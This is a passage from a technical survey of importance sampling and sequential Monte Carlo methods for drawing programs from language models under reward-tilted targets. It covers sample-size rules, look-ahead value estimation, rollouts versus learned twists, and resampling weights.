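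The ESS can also be high when the sample has missed an important program. Suppose that a model chooses among a million equally likely programs, one of which has half the target probability while the rest share the other half equally. A thousand draws miss the important program 99.9% of the time. The observed weights are then all equal and the ESS is 1,000, the maximum, although the sample lacks half the target. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, use an example of this form to show the limits of their diagnostic, the expected share of the largest weight. They also prove that a sampler will probably pass a common test based on estimated variance before the sample size exceeds a bound that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however hard the problem is. The largest-weight test detects many failures, but no calculation on the observed weights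 can rule out that the sample missed an important program.

### How many samples the target requires

Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the required number of samples is roughly

$$N \approx e^{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}$$

The rule holds when log(q/p) stays close to its average for most programs drawn from the target. A sample much larger than this is enough for accurate estimates, and a much smaller one can fail badly. Suppose that N is $e^t$ times the threshold. The average error, relative to the root-mean-square size of the quantity being estimated, is then at most

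$$e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr\nolimits_q\!\left(\log\frac{q}{p} > \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \frac{t}{2}\right)}$$

This bound applies to weights with a known constant Z, and a similar result covers self-normalised weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find the smallest possible error bounds, so the rule gives only the order of magnitude of the number of samples needed.

Conditioning on success is the simplest case. If the model succeeds with probability m, the target multiplies the probability of every successful program by 1/m. The divergence is therefore log(1/m), and the rule gives N ≈ 1/m, which is also the average number of draws needed to find one success. A model that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 100 draws to find a working program, and several times more to show how its working programs vary.

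Estimating rare features of the target takes more samples. In the two-step example, two draws produce one success on average, but only one success in ten starts with B. Programs that start with B and succeed therefore have a prior probability of 0.05, so estimating their share takes on the order of 20 draws. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) builds on this version of the rule and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such estimates to converge.

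For an exponential tilt, the divergence grows with λ at the rate $\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_q(R)$. The variance of a reward between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, so the divergence is at most λ²/8. At λ = 1 the threshold is therefore at most $e^{1/8} \approx 1.13$ samples. As λ grows, the threshold approaches one divided by the prior probability of the highest possible reward.

Long programs are harder to sample when the reward affects many separate choices. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider using samples of 100 fair-coin flips to represent 100 flips of a coin with a 70% chance of heads. The divergence is 8.2, so the rule gives about 3,700 samples. For 200 flips, the divergence doubles and the number rises to about 14 million. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives a stricter requirement based on the chi-squared divergence, the average of $(q/p-1)^2$ under the prior. As $N$ grows, ESS/$N$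 approaches $1/(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is this divergence. For 100 flips, the requirement is about 2.8 million samples. Under both rules, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with length, which is the main reason for weighting unfinished programs as well.

### Weighting statistical models

Domke applied the method to programs that describe data. A user explains a problem in ordinary words, and the open language model Llama-3.3-70B writes 1,024 candidate statistical models in Stan. The software fits each candidate and weights its predictions by an estimate of its marginal likelihood, which is the probability it gives to the data after averaging over its unknown parameters. The reward is the log marginal likelihood and λ = 1, so the target is a true Bayesian posterior over the statistical models.

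Here λ = 1 is not a weak tilt. Log likelihoods have no fixed range, and a difference of ten between two models gives a weight ratio of 22,026. One model often took nearly everything:

| Problem | Usable models | Models with most of the weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of a coin | 848–989 of 1,024, depending on the prompt | many | predictions follow the user's stated assumptions |
| Rain tomorrow | 960 of 1,024 | 1 | probability of rain 0.793, against 0.573 unweighted |
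| Election polls | 568 of 1,024 | 1 | little obvious benefit |
| Gold in a rod, 30 tests | 192 of 16,384 | 3 | sensible predictions |
| Gold in a rod, 150 tests | 71 of 16,384 | 1 | clearly better than unweighted |

In the rain problem, it had rained on 8 of 22 days, including the last three. Many models treated the days as independent and predicted about 36%, the overall rate. Others predicted about 67%, the rate at which one day matched the next. The dominant model used patterns over several days. A forecast for a single day is not enough to tell whether 0.793 was better than 0.573. Domke saw no obvious advantage from weighting in a fifth problem, on city temperatures. The clearest gain came in the gold rod problem with 150 tests, where less than 0.5% of the generated models were usable.

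When one model has all the weight, averaging amounts to selecting that model, and errors in its score matter as much as in best-of-N. Domke estimated each marginal likelihood with a lower bound, which can be looser for some models than for others. Stan also does not rescale some truncated distributions, so a half-normal distribution written as a truncated normal can halve the model's weight. That error counts against the model, but the likelihood-hacking programs described earlier would receive too much weight.

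### Recovering functions from examples

In program induction, a system finds a hidden function from examples of its inputs and outputs. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLM-PV, which prompts a language model for candidate programs, scores each on held-out examples and returns the best. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the program with the fewest errors on the data. LLM-PV uses no importance weights, and its scores do not influence later proposals. On tasks such as parity, pattern matching and testing for primes, it often found the exact rule from a small set of examples. The programs also worked on inputs far longer than those in the training data, while neural networks trained on the same examples failed to generalise reliably to the longer inputs.

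Selection is unusually safe on tasks like these, and weighting adds little, because the score clearly separates right programs from wrong ones. In a parity task, the output indicates whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. A rule that uses the wrong set is right on only half of random inputs, so its chance of passing all 30 held-out examples is about one in a billion. Among 1,000 such rules, the chance that any of them passes is about one in a million.

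Chan and Cotterell studied a harder version of the problem, in which many candidates fit the given examples and the system can request more. Their algorithm samples 64 programs and gives zero weight to any that contradict a known output. It groups the rest by their behaviour on 64 inputs, then requests the correct output for the input expected to give the most information about which group is right. It stops when one group has more than half the weight. If the ESS falls below 4, it samples new programs using a prompt that includes all the examples so far, and weights them by p/g to correct for the change of prompt.

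The algorithm was tested on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions, with six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and a limit of 30 examples per function. The baseline was an agent that chose its own questions and decided when to stop. Starting from one example, the algorithm raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B from 25% to 33%, and that of Olmo3-7B from 6% to 24% with fewer than half as many examples as the baseline. The accuracy of Ministral-8B fell from 24% to 17%.

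A separate comparison on 100 functions isolates the effect of the weights. Exact weights use the probability of the whole sampled text, including the reasoning before the code. Approximate weights use only the probability of the code, and uniform weights ignore p/g and treat all consistent programs alike. The table gives the average number of examples used:

| Model | Uniform | Approximate | Exact |
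|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 18.2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 14.9 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.0 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Olmo3-7B | 8.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.4 | 13.2 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.5 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

The approximation did almost no harm. Both kinds of importance weight reduced the number of examples used per function by between one and two and a half, but neither changed accuracy significantly, so the gains in accuracy must come mostly from other parts of the system. One control drew 112 programs, about as many as the full algorithm, kept those that fitted the first example and returned one from the largest group. With Qwen2.5-32B, it reached 22%, compared with 34% for the full algorithm. Much of this difference comes from the extra answers the full algorithm received to its questions. The choice of questions mattered less, since even random questions gave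 similar accuracy.

Most failures came from the programs the models proposed. Depending on the model, 13% to 49% of runs ended because no sampled program fitted the answers, and another 34% to 63% settled on a wrong function. The largest group in the first sample was right far less often than its share of the prior implied. Better weights cannot correct this overconfidence, because they reproduce the prior and its errors more faithfully. Drawing more programs did help in tests on three of the models, where accuracy was still rising at 256 programs, the largest number Chan and Cotterell tried.

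## Estimating the value of an unfinished program

A sampler can avoid much of the exponential computation that long programs require by dropping weak prefixes before it finishes them. To do this, it needs an estimate of each prefix's value, although the reward applies only to finished programs.

### The look-ahead value

A prefix is worth the average final weight over all the ways the model might finish it. This average is the prefix's look-ahead value:

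$$\psi_t(s_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{\lambda R(s_{1:T})} \mid s_{1:t}\right] = \sum_{s_{t+1:T}} p(s_{t+1:T} \mid s_{1:t})\,e^{\lambda R(s_{1:T})}$$

The value of a finished program is $e^{\lambda R}$, and the value of the empty prefix is Z. In the two-step example at λ = 1, the model succeeds with probability 0.9 after A, so ψ(A) = 0.9e + 0.1 ≈ 2.55. After B it succeeds with probability 0.1, so ψ(B) = 0.1e + 0.9 ≈ 1.17.

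Every completion consists of a next step and whatever follows it, so the sum splits into two stages:

$$\psi_t(s_{1:t}) = \sum_{s_{t+1}} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_{1:t})\,\psi_{t+1}(s_{1:t+1})$$

The value of a prefix is thus the average value of its one-step extensions. Zhao and colleagues prove this recursion up to a constant factor. They call ψ the optimal twist, where a twist is any function of the prefix that reweights the prior.

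With the exact values, a sampler could draw from the target one step at a time. It would choose each step in proportion to p·ψ, that is, with probability

$$p(s_t \mid s_{1:t-1})\,\frac{\psi_t(s_{1:t})}{\psi_{t-1}(s_{1:t-1})}$$

The recursion guarantees that these probabilities add up to one. In their product over all T steps, every intermediate ψ appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels and leaves $p(s_{1:T})\,e^{\lambda R(s_{1:T})}/Z$, which is q. In the example, the sampler picks A with probability 0.5 × 2.55/1.86 ≈ 0.68. It then picks a successful ending with probability 0.96 after A and 0.23 after B, so its overall probability of success is 0.73, the same as under the target. A single program drawn this way is an exact sample and needs no weight.

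The definition averages over completions by the untilted model, but its exponential already accounts for the sampler also tilting later steps. Just as log Z is the maximum of λ times the mean reward minus the divergence from the prior, log ψ is the maximum of the same quantity over all distributions on completions of the prefix.

### Why the exponential goes inside the average

Suppose the language model gives two prefixes the same probability. One always leads to a reward of 0.5, and the other leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability, so both have a mean reward of 0.5. At λ = 1, the safe prefix has value $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ and the risky one has value (1 + e)/2 ≈ 1.86. The target distribution gives the risky prefix more probability because raising the reward from 0.5 to 1 adds more weight than lowering it to 0 removes. Taking the exponential of the mean reward would give 1.65 for both.

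The preference for the risky prefix is much stronger at large λ. At λ = 10, ψ is 148 for the safe prefix and 11,014 for the risky one. Even a prefix with a 1% chance of full reward and a 99% chance of none has a ψ of 221, which is higher than that of the safe prefix with its certain reward of 0.5. Dividing log ψ by λ puts the value back on the scale of rewards, where the risky prefix has a value of 0.62 at λ = 1 and 0.93 at λ = 10. This rescaled value is close to the mean reward when λ is near zero, and close to the highest reward the model can reach from the prefix when λ is very large.

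### Estimating the value from rollouts

A sampler can estimate the value by letting the model finish the program K times and averaging the weights:

$$\hat\psi_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\lambda R^{(k)}}$$

Each rollout comes from the prior, so each term has expected value ψ. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any K, including K = 1, and its variance is proportional to 1/K.

In the two-step example at λ = 1, the estimate from a single rollout has a standard deviation of 0.52 after either first step. With one rollout from each, A ranks first if its rollout succeeds and B's fails, which happens 81% of the time. The two steps tie 18% of the time, and B ranks first 1% of the time. With three rollouts from each, A ranks first 98.4% of the time.

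An unbiased estimate can still almost always be wrong. At λ = 10, a prefix that succeeds 1% of the time has a value of 221. There is an 85% chance that sixteen rollouts all fail, which gives an estimate of 1. If exactly one succeeds, the estimate is about 1,378. Estimating ψ from rollouts is importance sampling from the prefix onwards, so it needs many samples under a strong tilt, for the same reasons as before.

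Unbiased estimates can also lead to biased choices. Suppose the prior gives two first steps a probability of 1/2 each, and one leads to success half the time while the other never does. At λ = 1, the target distribution gives the better step a probability of 65.0%. A sampler that runs one rollout from each step and chooses in proportion to the estimates picks the better step 61.6% of the time, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages.

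### Pilot look-ahead

Statisticians solved this problem in 2002. *Lookahead Strategies for Sequential Monte Carlo* (Lin, Chen and Liu, 2013) traces the solution to two papers from that year, one on decoding wireless signals and one on finding low-energy shapes of polymers. The algorithm, called pilot look-ahead, samples a random continuation (a pilot) from each possible next step to estimate that step's value. It then chooses a step with probability proportional to p times the estimated value, and multiplies the particle's weight by the sum of those products over all the options. That sum cancels the denominator of the choice probability, so each step's expected weight is exactly p·ψ. In the example above, the expected weights are 0.93 and 0.50, which restores the correct share of 65%.

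Lin and colleagues prove that the weights vary more than they would with exact look-ahead, and that the excess variance shrinks like 1/K with K pilots per option. Their algorithm tries every possible next step, which is feasible for a small set of radio symbols but not for blocks of code. For quantities with infinitely many possible values, they suggest sampling a few candidates and running pilots from those. A program sampler can do the same with candidate blocks. If it draws only one candidate per particle, the pilots affect only which particles it later copies, not which block it adds next.

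### Shortened rollouts

Stopping a rollout early saves computation but leaves another unfinished program, so a short rollout is useful only if something informative is available before the program is complete. Lin and colleagues studied systems in which new data arrive at every step, so even a two-step pilot rollout has data to match. Short rollouts also suit the power distribution as a target, because the model's own probabilities are available at every token. *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds*, by Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, uses short rollouts to estimate future value for that target without a verifier.

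Markovic-Voronov and colleagues also stop their rollouts after a set number of blocks. They combine a reward with the power distribution at α = 4, so the weight of each rollout includes the cube of its probability. Two continuations whose log probabilities differ by 2 then differ in weight by a factor of about 400. A short horizon limits this variation, but the estimate covers only the next few blocks and can miss a later failure.

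Lin and colleagues prove that an extra step of look-ahead increases the error whenever it adds more sampling noise than information, which always happens if the new data are irrelevant to the current choice. In their wireless experiment, which gave every method about the same processor time, looking one step ahead reduced decoding errors compared with not looking ahead. Looking two steps ahead increased them, partly because the pilots relied on predictions of the radio channel that could be very inaccurate.

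### In what sense the value is optimal

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues prove that no function of the prefix predicts the final weight with a smaller mean squared error than the look-ahead weight. This is because the look-ahead weight is the expected final weight given the prefix, and a conditional expectation minimises mean squared error. If the sampler estimates the look-ahead weight from J rollouts instead of using its exact value, the additional error is at most a constant divided by J.

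In the two-step example at λ = 1, the exact values predict the final weight with a mean squared error of 0.27, and estimates from one rollout per prefix have an error of 0.53. A sampler without look-ahead gives every prefix a weight of 1 when the reward comes last, which has an error of 1.48. The best constant weight, 1.86, has an error of 0.74, which is still higher than the error with one rollout. This is the fairer comparison, because a factor common to all particles cancels when the sampler normalises the weights.

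The same calculation shows when rollouts are worse than nothing. Let ρ be the share of the variance in final weights that the prefix determines. As a fraction of the total variance, K rollouts add an error of (1 − ρ)/K to that of the exact values, and the best constant adds ρ. Rollouts therefore predict better than a constant only if

$$K > \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

In the example, ρ is 0.64, and one rollout is enough. If the success rates after A and B were 0.55 and 0.45, ρ would be 0.01, and the sampler would need at least 100 rollouts per prefix.

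The best score for choosing which prefixes to copy also differs slightly from the best predictor of the final weights. Lin and colleagues prove that the final weights vary least when the copying score is the root mean square of the future weight, not the mean. At λ = 10 the values of A and B are in the ratio 9 to 1, while their root mean squares are in the ratio 3 to 1. A sampler that copies by value keeps very few prefixes that start with B, and any success among them carries nine times the weight of a success after A. Copying by root mean square keeps more of the prefixes that start with B and reduces that factor to three.

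### When errors leave the target unchanged

A sampler can target the right distribution even when its values are inaccurate. Let v be any positive score for prefixes. At each step except the last, the sampler multiplies a particle's weight by the new score divided by the previous one. At the last step, it multiplies the weight by $e^{\lambda R}$ divided by the previous score. The intermediate scores cancel, so the product of these factors is $e^{\lambda R}$ up to a constant for any v. Zhao and colleagues rely on this when they use learned twists. *LatticeSMC* (Wang, Wang and Cai, 2026) proves it for any score of a partial output and concludes that a poor score makes the weights more variable but does not change the target. If the scores come from rollouts, the sampler has to store each estimate and divide by that same number at the next step, because a fresh estimate would not cancel.

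This protection applies only to scores that cancel. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues define their target as the language model's probability multiplied by the scores of all the prefixes, so a process reward model's errors in scoring partial solutions become part of the target.

### Learned values

A network that predicts ψ from the prefix replaces a batch of rollouts with one quick calculation. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on models that generate a sequence by filling in masked positions over many rounds. In protein design, using more sampled completions per estimate gave higher rewards, but the running time grew in proportion. The trained network adds less than 5% to the computation needed for one pass through the model, but it must first be trained, which also requires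 reward evaluations.

A learned twist has another advantage when the steps are single tokens. Zhao and colleagues design it to give a value for every possible next token in one pass, so the sampler can draw tokens directly in proportion to p·ψ. They prove that, for given twists, sampling this way minimises the variance of the weights at each step. There are too many possible blocks of code to evaluate them all, so a block-level sampler can use a learned value only to compare blocks the model has already written.

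The obvious way to train the network is to sample prefixes from the model, estimate their values from rollouts, and fit the network to those estimates by regression. Kim and colleagues point out that most of these prefixes are ordinary, so the network can be inaccurate on the prefixes that matter most under the target. Zhao and colleagues use a contrastive method, which raises the twist's value on samples from the target and lowers it on samples from the distribution that the current twist produces. This method needs samples from the target, which the twist was supposed to make easier to get. In practice, the sampler supplies approximate ones.

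That circle breaks down when the target favours very rare outputs. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, studied a small story-writing model and a target that strongly favours toxic stories. Rejection sampling accepted only 0.06% of the model's stories, so a batch of 100 ordinary samples would contain no acceptable example about 94% of the time. They fine-tuned the model on the sampler's output, trained a new twist for the tuned model, and repeated the process, correcting the weights each time so that the target stayed the same. The divergence between the target and the distribution that proposes tokens fell from 7.97 to 7.03 after one round and to 7.02 after two. However, the method loses the main advantage of sampling, which is that the model needs no training.

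Nguyen and colleagues also describe a version of their sampler that uses less compute, in which a head, a small network attached to the model, learns offline from rollouts to predict future value.

Process reward models are often already available, but their scores need conversion. Suppose the reward is pass or fail and the process reward model correctly predicts the probability m that a prefix will lead to a pass. The look-ahead value is then

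$$\psi = 1 + m\,(e^{\lambda} - 1)$$

Using $e^{\lambda m}$ instead, which puts the average inside the exponential, can give a large error when λ is large. At λ = 1 it favours A over B by a factor of 2.23, close to the correct 2.17. At λ = 10 it gives a factor of 2,981 when the correct one is 9, so the sampler would almost never continue from B.

Some process reward models score whether the latest step is correct, rather than how likely the model writing the program is to finish it. A sound but difficult plan has a lower look-ahead value for a weak model than for a strong one. Rollouts automatically account for the model's ability, because the same model writes both the rollouts and the rest of the program.

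### A predictor that fitted well and ranked badly

Wang and colleagues tested a learned value on a model that generates dance to music in four five-second chunks. One of their rewards, for repetition, measured how closely each chunk resembled the one two chunks earlier, so there was no reward until the third chunk. They trained a network to predict the log of the look-ahead value, using 4,000 prefixes with eight rollouts from each.

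Across different pieces of music, the predictor explained 90% of the variance in future reward. Within one set of particles, all generated for the same piece, its correlation with values estimated from 16 rollouts was −0.04 after the first chunk and 0.35 after the second. The predictor had learned which pieces lead to more repetition. This does not help a sampler, because every particle in a set shares the same prompt, and a factor that depends only on the prompt cancels in the normalised weights.

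With 32 particles, the predictor lowered the mean reward from 0.924 to 0.871, compared with a sampler that used no look-ahead. The table gives the changes for this and other ways of estimating the value:

| Source of the value | Fit across prompts (R²) | Correlation within a set, after first chunk | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor, 4-million-parameter dance model | 0.90 | −0.04 | −0.053 |
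| Predictor, 38-million-parameter dance model | 0.91 | not measured | −0.018 |
| Predictor trained to compare prefixes within a set | not measured | 0.01 | −0.014 |
| 16 rollouts per particle | not applicable | 1 by definition | +0.058 |

The last row shows that the prefixes contained useful information that the trained predictors failed to extract. Training the network on comparisons within a set did not help much, probably because the rollout estimates it learned from had errors almost as large as the real differences between prefixes. Averaging five networks changed little. Shrinking the predictions towards a constant removed the harm only because the predictions no longer had any influence.

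Wang and colleagues used a tilt equivalent to λ = 50, at which an error of 0.1 in predicted reward changes a weight by a factor of 148. The same predictor would distort the weights far less at λ = 1. The problem with the fit, however, does not depend on λ, and it also applies directly to process reward models. A model can predict well which mathematics problems are easy and still fail to identify which of ten attempts at one problem is likely to succeed. Only a test that compares attempts at the same problem can reveal this failure.

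They recommend measuring how much of the future reward the prefix determines, for a fixed prompt, before running any look-ahead. In their music generator, the first of four chunks determined 47% of the variance in how well the finished clip matched its description, and the first three determined 66%. This match score can be computed on an unfinished clip, so the sampler could use it as the value without any rollouts. For a reward that measured how well the dance followed the beat, the prefix determined at most 14% of the variance in the future weights. A sampler would then need at least seven rollouts per prefix to improve on a constant value estimate, by the inequality above.

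### Rollouts or more particles

Rollouts use computation that could otherwise generate more particles. If a sampler runs K rollouts from every prefix of a T-step program, generating each particle takes 1 + K(T − 1)/2 times as much computation as it would without rollouts. Each particle also needs 1 + K(T − 1) reward evaluations instead of one. With five steps and three rollouts per prefix, that is 7 times the computation for generation and 13 reward evaluations. The extra evaluations matter more than the extra generation when computing the reward requires running a workflow on a whole validation set.

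On the repetition reward, Wang and colleagues compared one, two and four rollouts per particle with a sampler that spent the same computation on extra particles. The extra particles did better in all six comparisons, by 0.009 to 0.071, and only the smallest margin was within the statistical uncertainty. For example, 24 particles with no rollouts did better than four particles with four rollouts each. With so few rollouts, the noisy estimates made the sampler discard prefixes that it should have kept. Using 16 rollouts improved the results, but each particle then took 21 times as much computation, and Wang and colleagues did not report a result for 672 particles without rollouts, which would have used the same total.

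Lin and colleagues reached a similar result in tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. With 3,000 particles, an extensive look-ahead reduced the error from 0.817 to 0.813 but took 53 times as long as the plain method. When limited to about the same time as the plain method, it could run only 60 particles, and the error rose to 0.906. The best method at equal time had an error of 0.815, using 2,400 particles and looking ahead only when the current estimate was still uncertain, on average about a quarter of a step. These systems provide new data at every step, so a plain sampler can remove weak particles without looking ahead. Look-ahead can help more with a program whose only reward comes at the end, because the sampler has no such data along the way.

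When the reward gives partial credit, a search with rollouts can be much more likely to find a correct program than sampling complete programs. Suppose a program has three blocks, the model writes each one correctly one time in ten, and the reward is the share of correct blocks. A search could write 20 candidates for the first block, run three rollouts from each, and keep the candidate with the highest average reward. It could do the same for the second block, then write and test 20 versions of the third. This takes 240 blocks, including the rollouts, and produces a fully correct program 65% of the time. Using the same 240 blocks to write 80 complete programs produces at least one fully correct program only 8% of the time.

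The advantage disappears if the reward is 1 for a fully correct program and 0 otherwise. A rollout from a correct first block then succeeds one time in a hundred. About two of the 20 candidates are correct, and their six rollouts include a success only 6% of the time, so the choice of the first block is nearly random. Any rollout that succeeds is already a finished, passing program, so a user who wants only one can stop there.

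Yuan and colleagues list the computation needed for BayesFlow's parallel rollouts as a limitation and suggest adjusting the settings while the sampler runs. Because their tilt is weak, noise in the rollouts does little harm, but even exact values would shift the choice between prefixes only modestly. They also suggest a better memory for high-scoring rollouts. Each rollout is a complete workflow that the system has already run and scored, so keeping the best ones makes further use of some of the computation spent on looking ahead.

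## Building programs step by step with resampling

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) uses the values of prefixes to build a set of finished programs that approximates the target distribution. It carries N particles forward together and moves computation from weak prefixes to strong ones as it goes. Each round has four parts:

1. Extend every prefix by one step drawn from the prior.
2. Estimate the look-ahead value of each extended prefix, and store the estimate with the particle.
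3. Weight each particle by its new value divided by the value stored in the previous round.
4. Resample, by drawing N particles with replacement in proportion to their weights.

After T rounds, every particle is a finished program. The last round needs no estimate, because the sampler can run each program and compute $e^{\lambda R}$ directly. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents this form of the algorithm for language models, with a process reward model supplying the values.

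Statisticians have used SMC, at first called particle filtering, since the early 1990s. Naesseth and colleagues show its advantage on long sequences in a small experiment that uses ten particles to reconstruct a series of hidden numbers from noisy measurements. They score each method by the average log density per step of its samples under the target. For 10 steps, the score is −2.76 without resampling and −2.47 with it. For 40 steps, it falls to −9.86 without resampling but only to −2.77 with it.

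### Where the weight comes from

SMC has an intermediate target for each round. For prefixes of length t, the natural choice is

$$\pi_t(s_{1:t}) = \frac{p(s_{1:t})\,\psi_t(s_{1:t})}{Z}$$

This is the distribution of the first t steps of a program drawn from q. Suppose that the particles follow $\pi_{t-1}$ after round t − 1. Extending each one with a step from the prior multiplies its probability by $p(s_t \mid s_{1:t-1})$, so the extended prefixes follow $p(s_{1:t})\,\psi_{t-1}(s_{1:t-1})/Z$. The importance weight is the probability that the sampler wants divided by the probability that it has:

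$$w_t = \frac{p(s_{1:t})\,\psi_t(s_{1:t})/Z}{p(s_{1:t})\,\psi_{t-1}(s_{1:t-1})/Z} = \frac{\psi_t(s_{1:t})}{\psi_{t-1}(s_{1:t-1})}$$

The weight therefore measures how much the latest step changed the prefix's value. In the two-step example at λ = 1, the empty prefix has value Z ≈ 1.86, so A gets a weight of 1.37 and B gets 0.63. In the second round, a success after A has a weight of only 1.07, because A's first-round weight already accounted for the chance of success, while a success after B has a weight of 2.32.

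A finite set of particles only approximates $\pi_{t-1}$. Naesseth and colleagues point out that the formula treats this approximation as exact, and that the convergence theory for SMC justifies this.

### Why inaccurate values leave the target intact

As the previous section explained, any positive estimate v can stand in for ψ, because its intermediate values cancel in the product of a program's weights:

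$$\frac{v_1}{v_0}\cdot\frac{v_2}{v_1}\cdots\frac{e^{\lambda R}}{v_{T-1}} = \frac{e^{\lambda R}}{v_0}$$

The starting value $v_0$ is the same for every particle, so it cancels when the sampler normalises the weights. Resampling does not change this result. A particle with three times the weight of another gets three times as many copies on average, so the factor of three moves from the weight to the number of copies. McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) note in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo and Small Language Models* that after resampling, a single particle's weight no longer equals its full importance weight, but the set of particles still approximates the target.

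Suppose the estimates in the two-step example are badly wrong, with v(A) = 1 and v(B) = 3. After the first round, only a quarter of the particles start with A. In the second round, the sampler divides the weight of every program that starts with B by 3, which restores the correct share. The table shows what happens in a large sample at λ = 1:

| Values for A and B | Particles starting with A after round 1 | Final weighted share of A | Final ESS, share of N |
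|---|---|---|---|
| exact (2.55 and 1.17) | 68.5% | 68.5% | 92% |
| no look-ahead (1 and 1) | 50% | 68.5% | 82% |
| reversed (1 and 3) | 25% | 68.5% | 47% |

The cost of a bad value is uneven weights, and hence a need for more particles.

McCurdy and colleagues use this freedom in a tool for students of English. They want a small language model to use a particular construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb in "-ing". Checking for the construction with a parser is slow, and reliable only when the sentence is complete. Their sampler therefore uses a fast text search to favour unfinished sentences that contain a word such as "enjoy", and runs the parser once at the end. With hand-written checks of this kind, SMC raised the share of replies with the right construction from 58% to as much as 98% for a model with half a billion parameters.

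Later weights cannot correct a value of zero, because it removes the prefix permanently. McCurdy and colleagues therefore allow a value of zero only if every completion of the prefix would also have zero weight.

Dividing by a fresh estimate instead of the stored one biases the result. In the earlier example where one first step succeeds half the time and the other never does, suppose the sampler weights each first step using one rollout and later divides by the estimate from a new rollout. The better step's share then converges to 70.3% instead of 65.0%, because the average of 1/v, where v is the fresh estimate, is larger than one divided by the average of v. Using more rollouts per estimate reduces this error, but adding particles does not remove it.

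### Counting early promise more than once

The algorithm Yuan and colleagues published for BayesFlow in January 2026 uses a different weight from the one above. In every round it extends each prefix from the prior, averages $e^{R}$ over the rollouts, and resamples in proportion to that average, without dividing by the previous value. In their convergence proof, they treat this as SMC for the target q. They do not derive the effect of the missing denominator, although the derivation takes only a few lines.

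The first round is correct, because the previous value is the same constant for every particle. It leaves first steps with probabilities proportional to $p(s_1)\,\psi_1(s_1)$. The second round extends these prefixes and multiplies by $\psi_2$, which gives $p(s_{1:2})\,\psi_1\,\psi_2$. The factor $\psi_1$ is still there, since nothing has divided it out. After T rounds with resampling in each, the particles converge to

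$$\tilde q(s_{1:T}) \propto p(s_{1:T})\,e^{\lambda R(s_{1:T})}\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}\psi_t(s_{1:t})$$

This is the intended target multiplied by the values of all the program's unfinished prefixes. Noise in the rollouts does not change the limit, because each round uses new rollouts and their average is unbiased. Adding particles brings the sampler closer to $\tilde q$, which in general is not q.

In the two-step example, the sampler counts the value of the first step twice. The share of A should be 2.55/(2.55 + 1.17), or 0.685. With double counting, it is

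$$\frac{2.55^2}{2.55^2 + 1.17^2} \approx 0.825$$

The size of the distortion depends on how early the program's reward is determined. If the first step determines it, every factor equals $e^{\lambda R}$, and the sampler behaves as if the tilt strength were λT. With five steps and λ = 1, a perfect program then outweighs a useless one by a factor of 148 instead of 2.7. If all unfinished prefixes are equally promising until the last step, the extra factors are equal and cancel.

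Padding also makes the distortion depend on length. A workflow that is complete after two blocks has three empty steps in a five-step run, and the algorithm multiplies by the workflow's $e^{R}$ again at each of them. The correct weight would multiply by one at an empty step, because the value has not changed.

Double counting can raise the reward. In the example, it raises the success rate from 73% under q to 83%, which may suit a user who only wants the best program found. But a correct sampler with λ = 1.61 has the same success rate with 77% of its programs starting with A, so it stays closer to the model's own mix of approaches. The correction also adds almost no computation, because the sampler already has the estimate it needs to divide by.

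BayesFlow appeared in a conference volume in March 2026. In the abstract of that version, Yuan and colleagues again claim convergence to the target but do not give the formula for the weight, so the abstract does not show whether the formula has changed. The derivation above applies to the January 2026 version of the algorithm.

### Better ways to propose the next step

If the sampler draws the next step from a proposal g instead of the prior, the weight needs the same p/g correction as for finished programs:

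$$w_t = \frac{p(s_t \mid s_{1:t-1})}{g(s_t \mid s_{1:t-1})}\cdot\frac{v_t(s_{1:t})}{v_{t-1}(s_{1:t-1})}$$

As with learned values, drawing the step in proportion to $p\,v_t$ minimises the variance of the new weights, because the weight is then the same whichever step the sampler draws. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the corresponding result for targets that combine the probabilities of several language models. If the values are exact, every weight equals one and there is no need to resample.

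A proposal that favours good steps too strongly can be worse than the prior. In the two-step example with exact values, drawing the first step from the prior gives an ESS of 88% of N. A prompt that makes the model choose A 90% of the time lowers the ESS to 66%, because the few particles that start with B then get weights of 3.15.

For blocks of code, pilot look-ahead uses M candidate blocks per particle. The particle's weight is the average of the M estimated values divided by the previous value. With M = 1 this is the basic algorithm, and as M grows it approaches the best one-step proposal.

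Golowich and colleagues use rejection instead. Their sampler picks a random prefix from the previous round, extends it with a step from the model, and accepts the result with probability

$$\frac{v_t(s_{1:t})}{\eta\,v_{t-1}(s_{1:t-1})}$$

It repeats this until it has N acceptances, all with equal weight. The constant η must be at least the largest ratio of values, so that the acceptance probability never exceeds one. With exact values, an acceptance takes η attempts on average. At λ = 1 and with rewards between 0 and 1, η = e is enough, so the average is fewer than three attempts per acceptance. But each attempt needs its own value estimate, which takes a lot of compute when the values come from rollouts.

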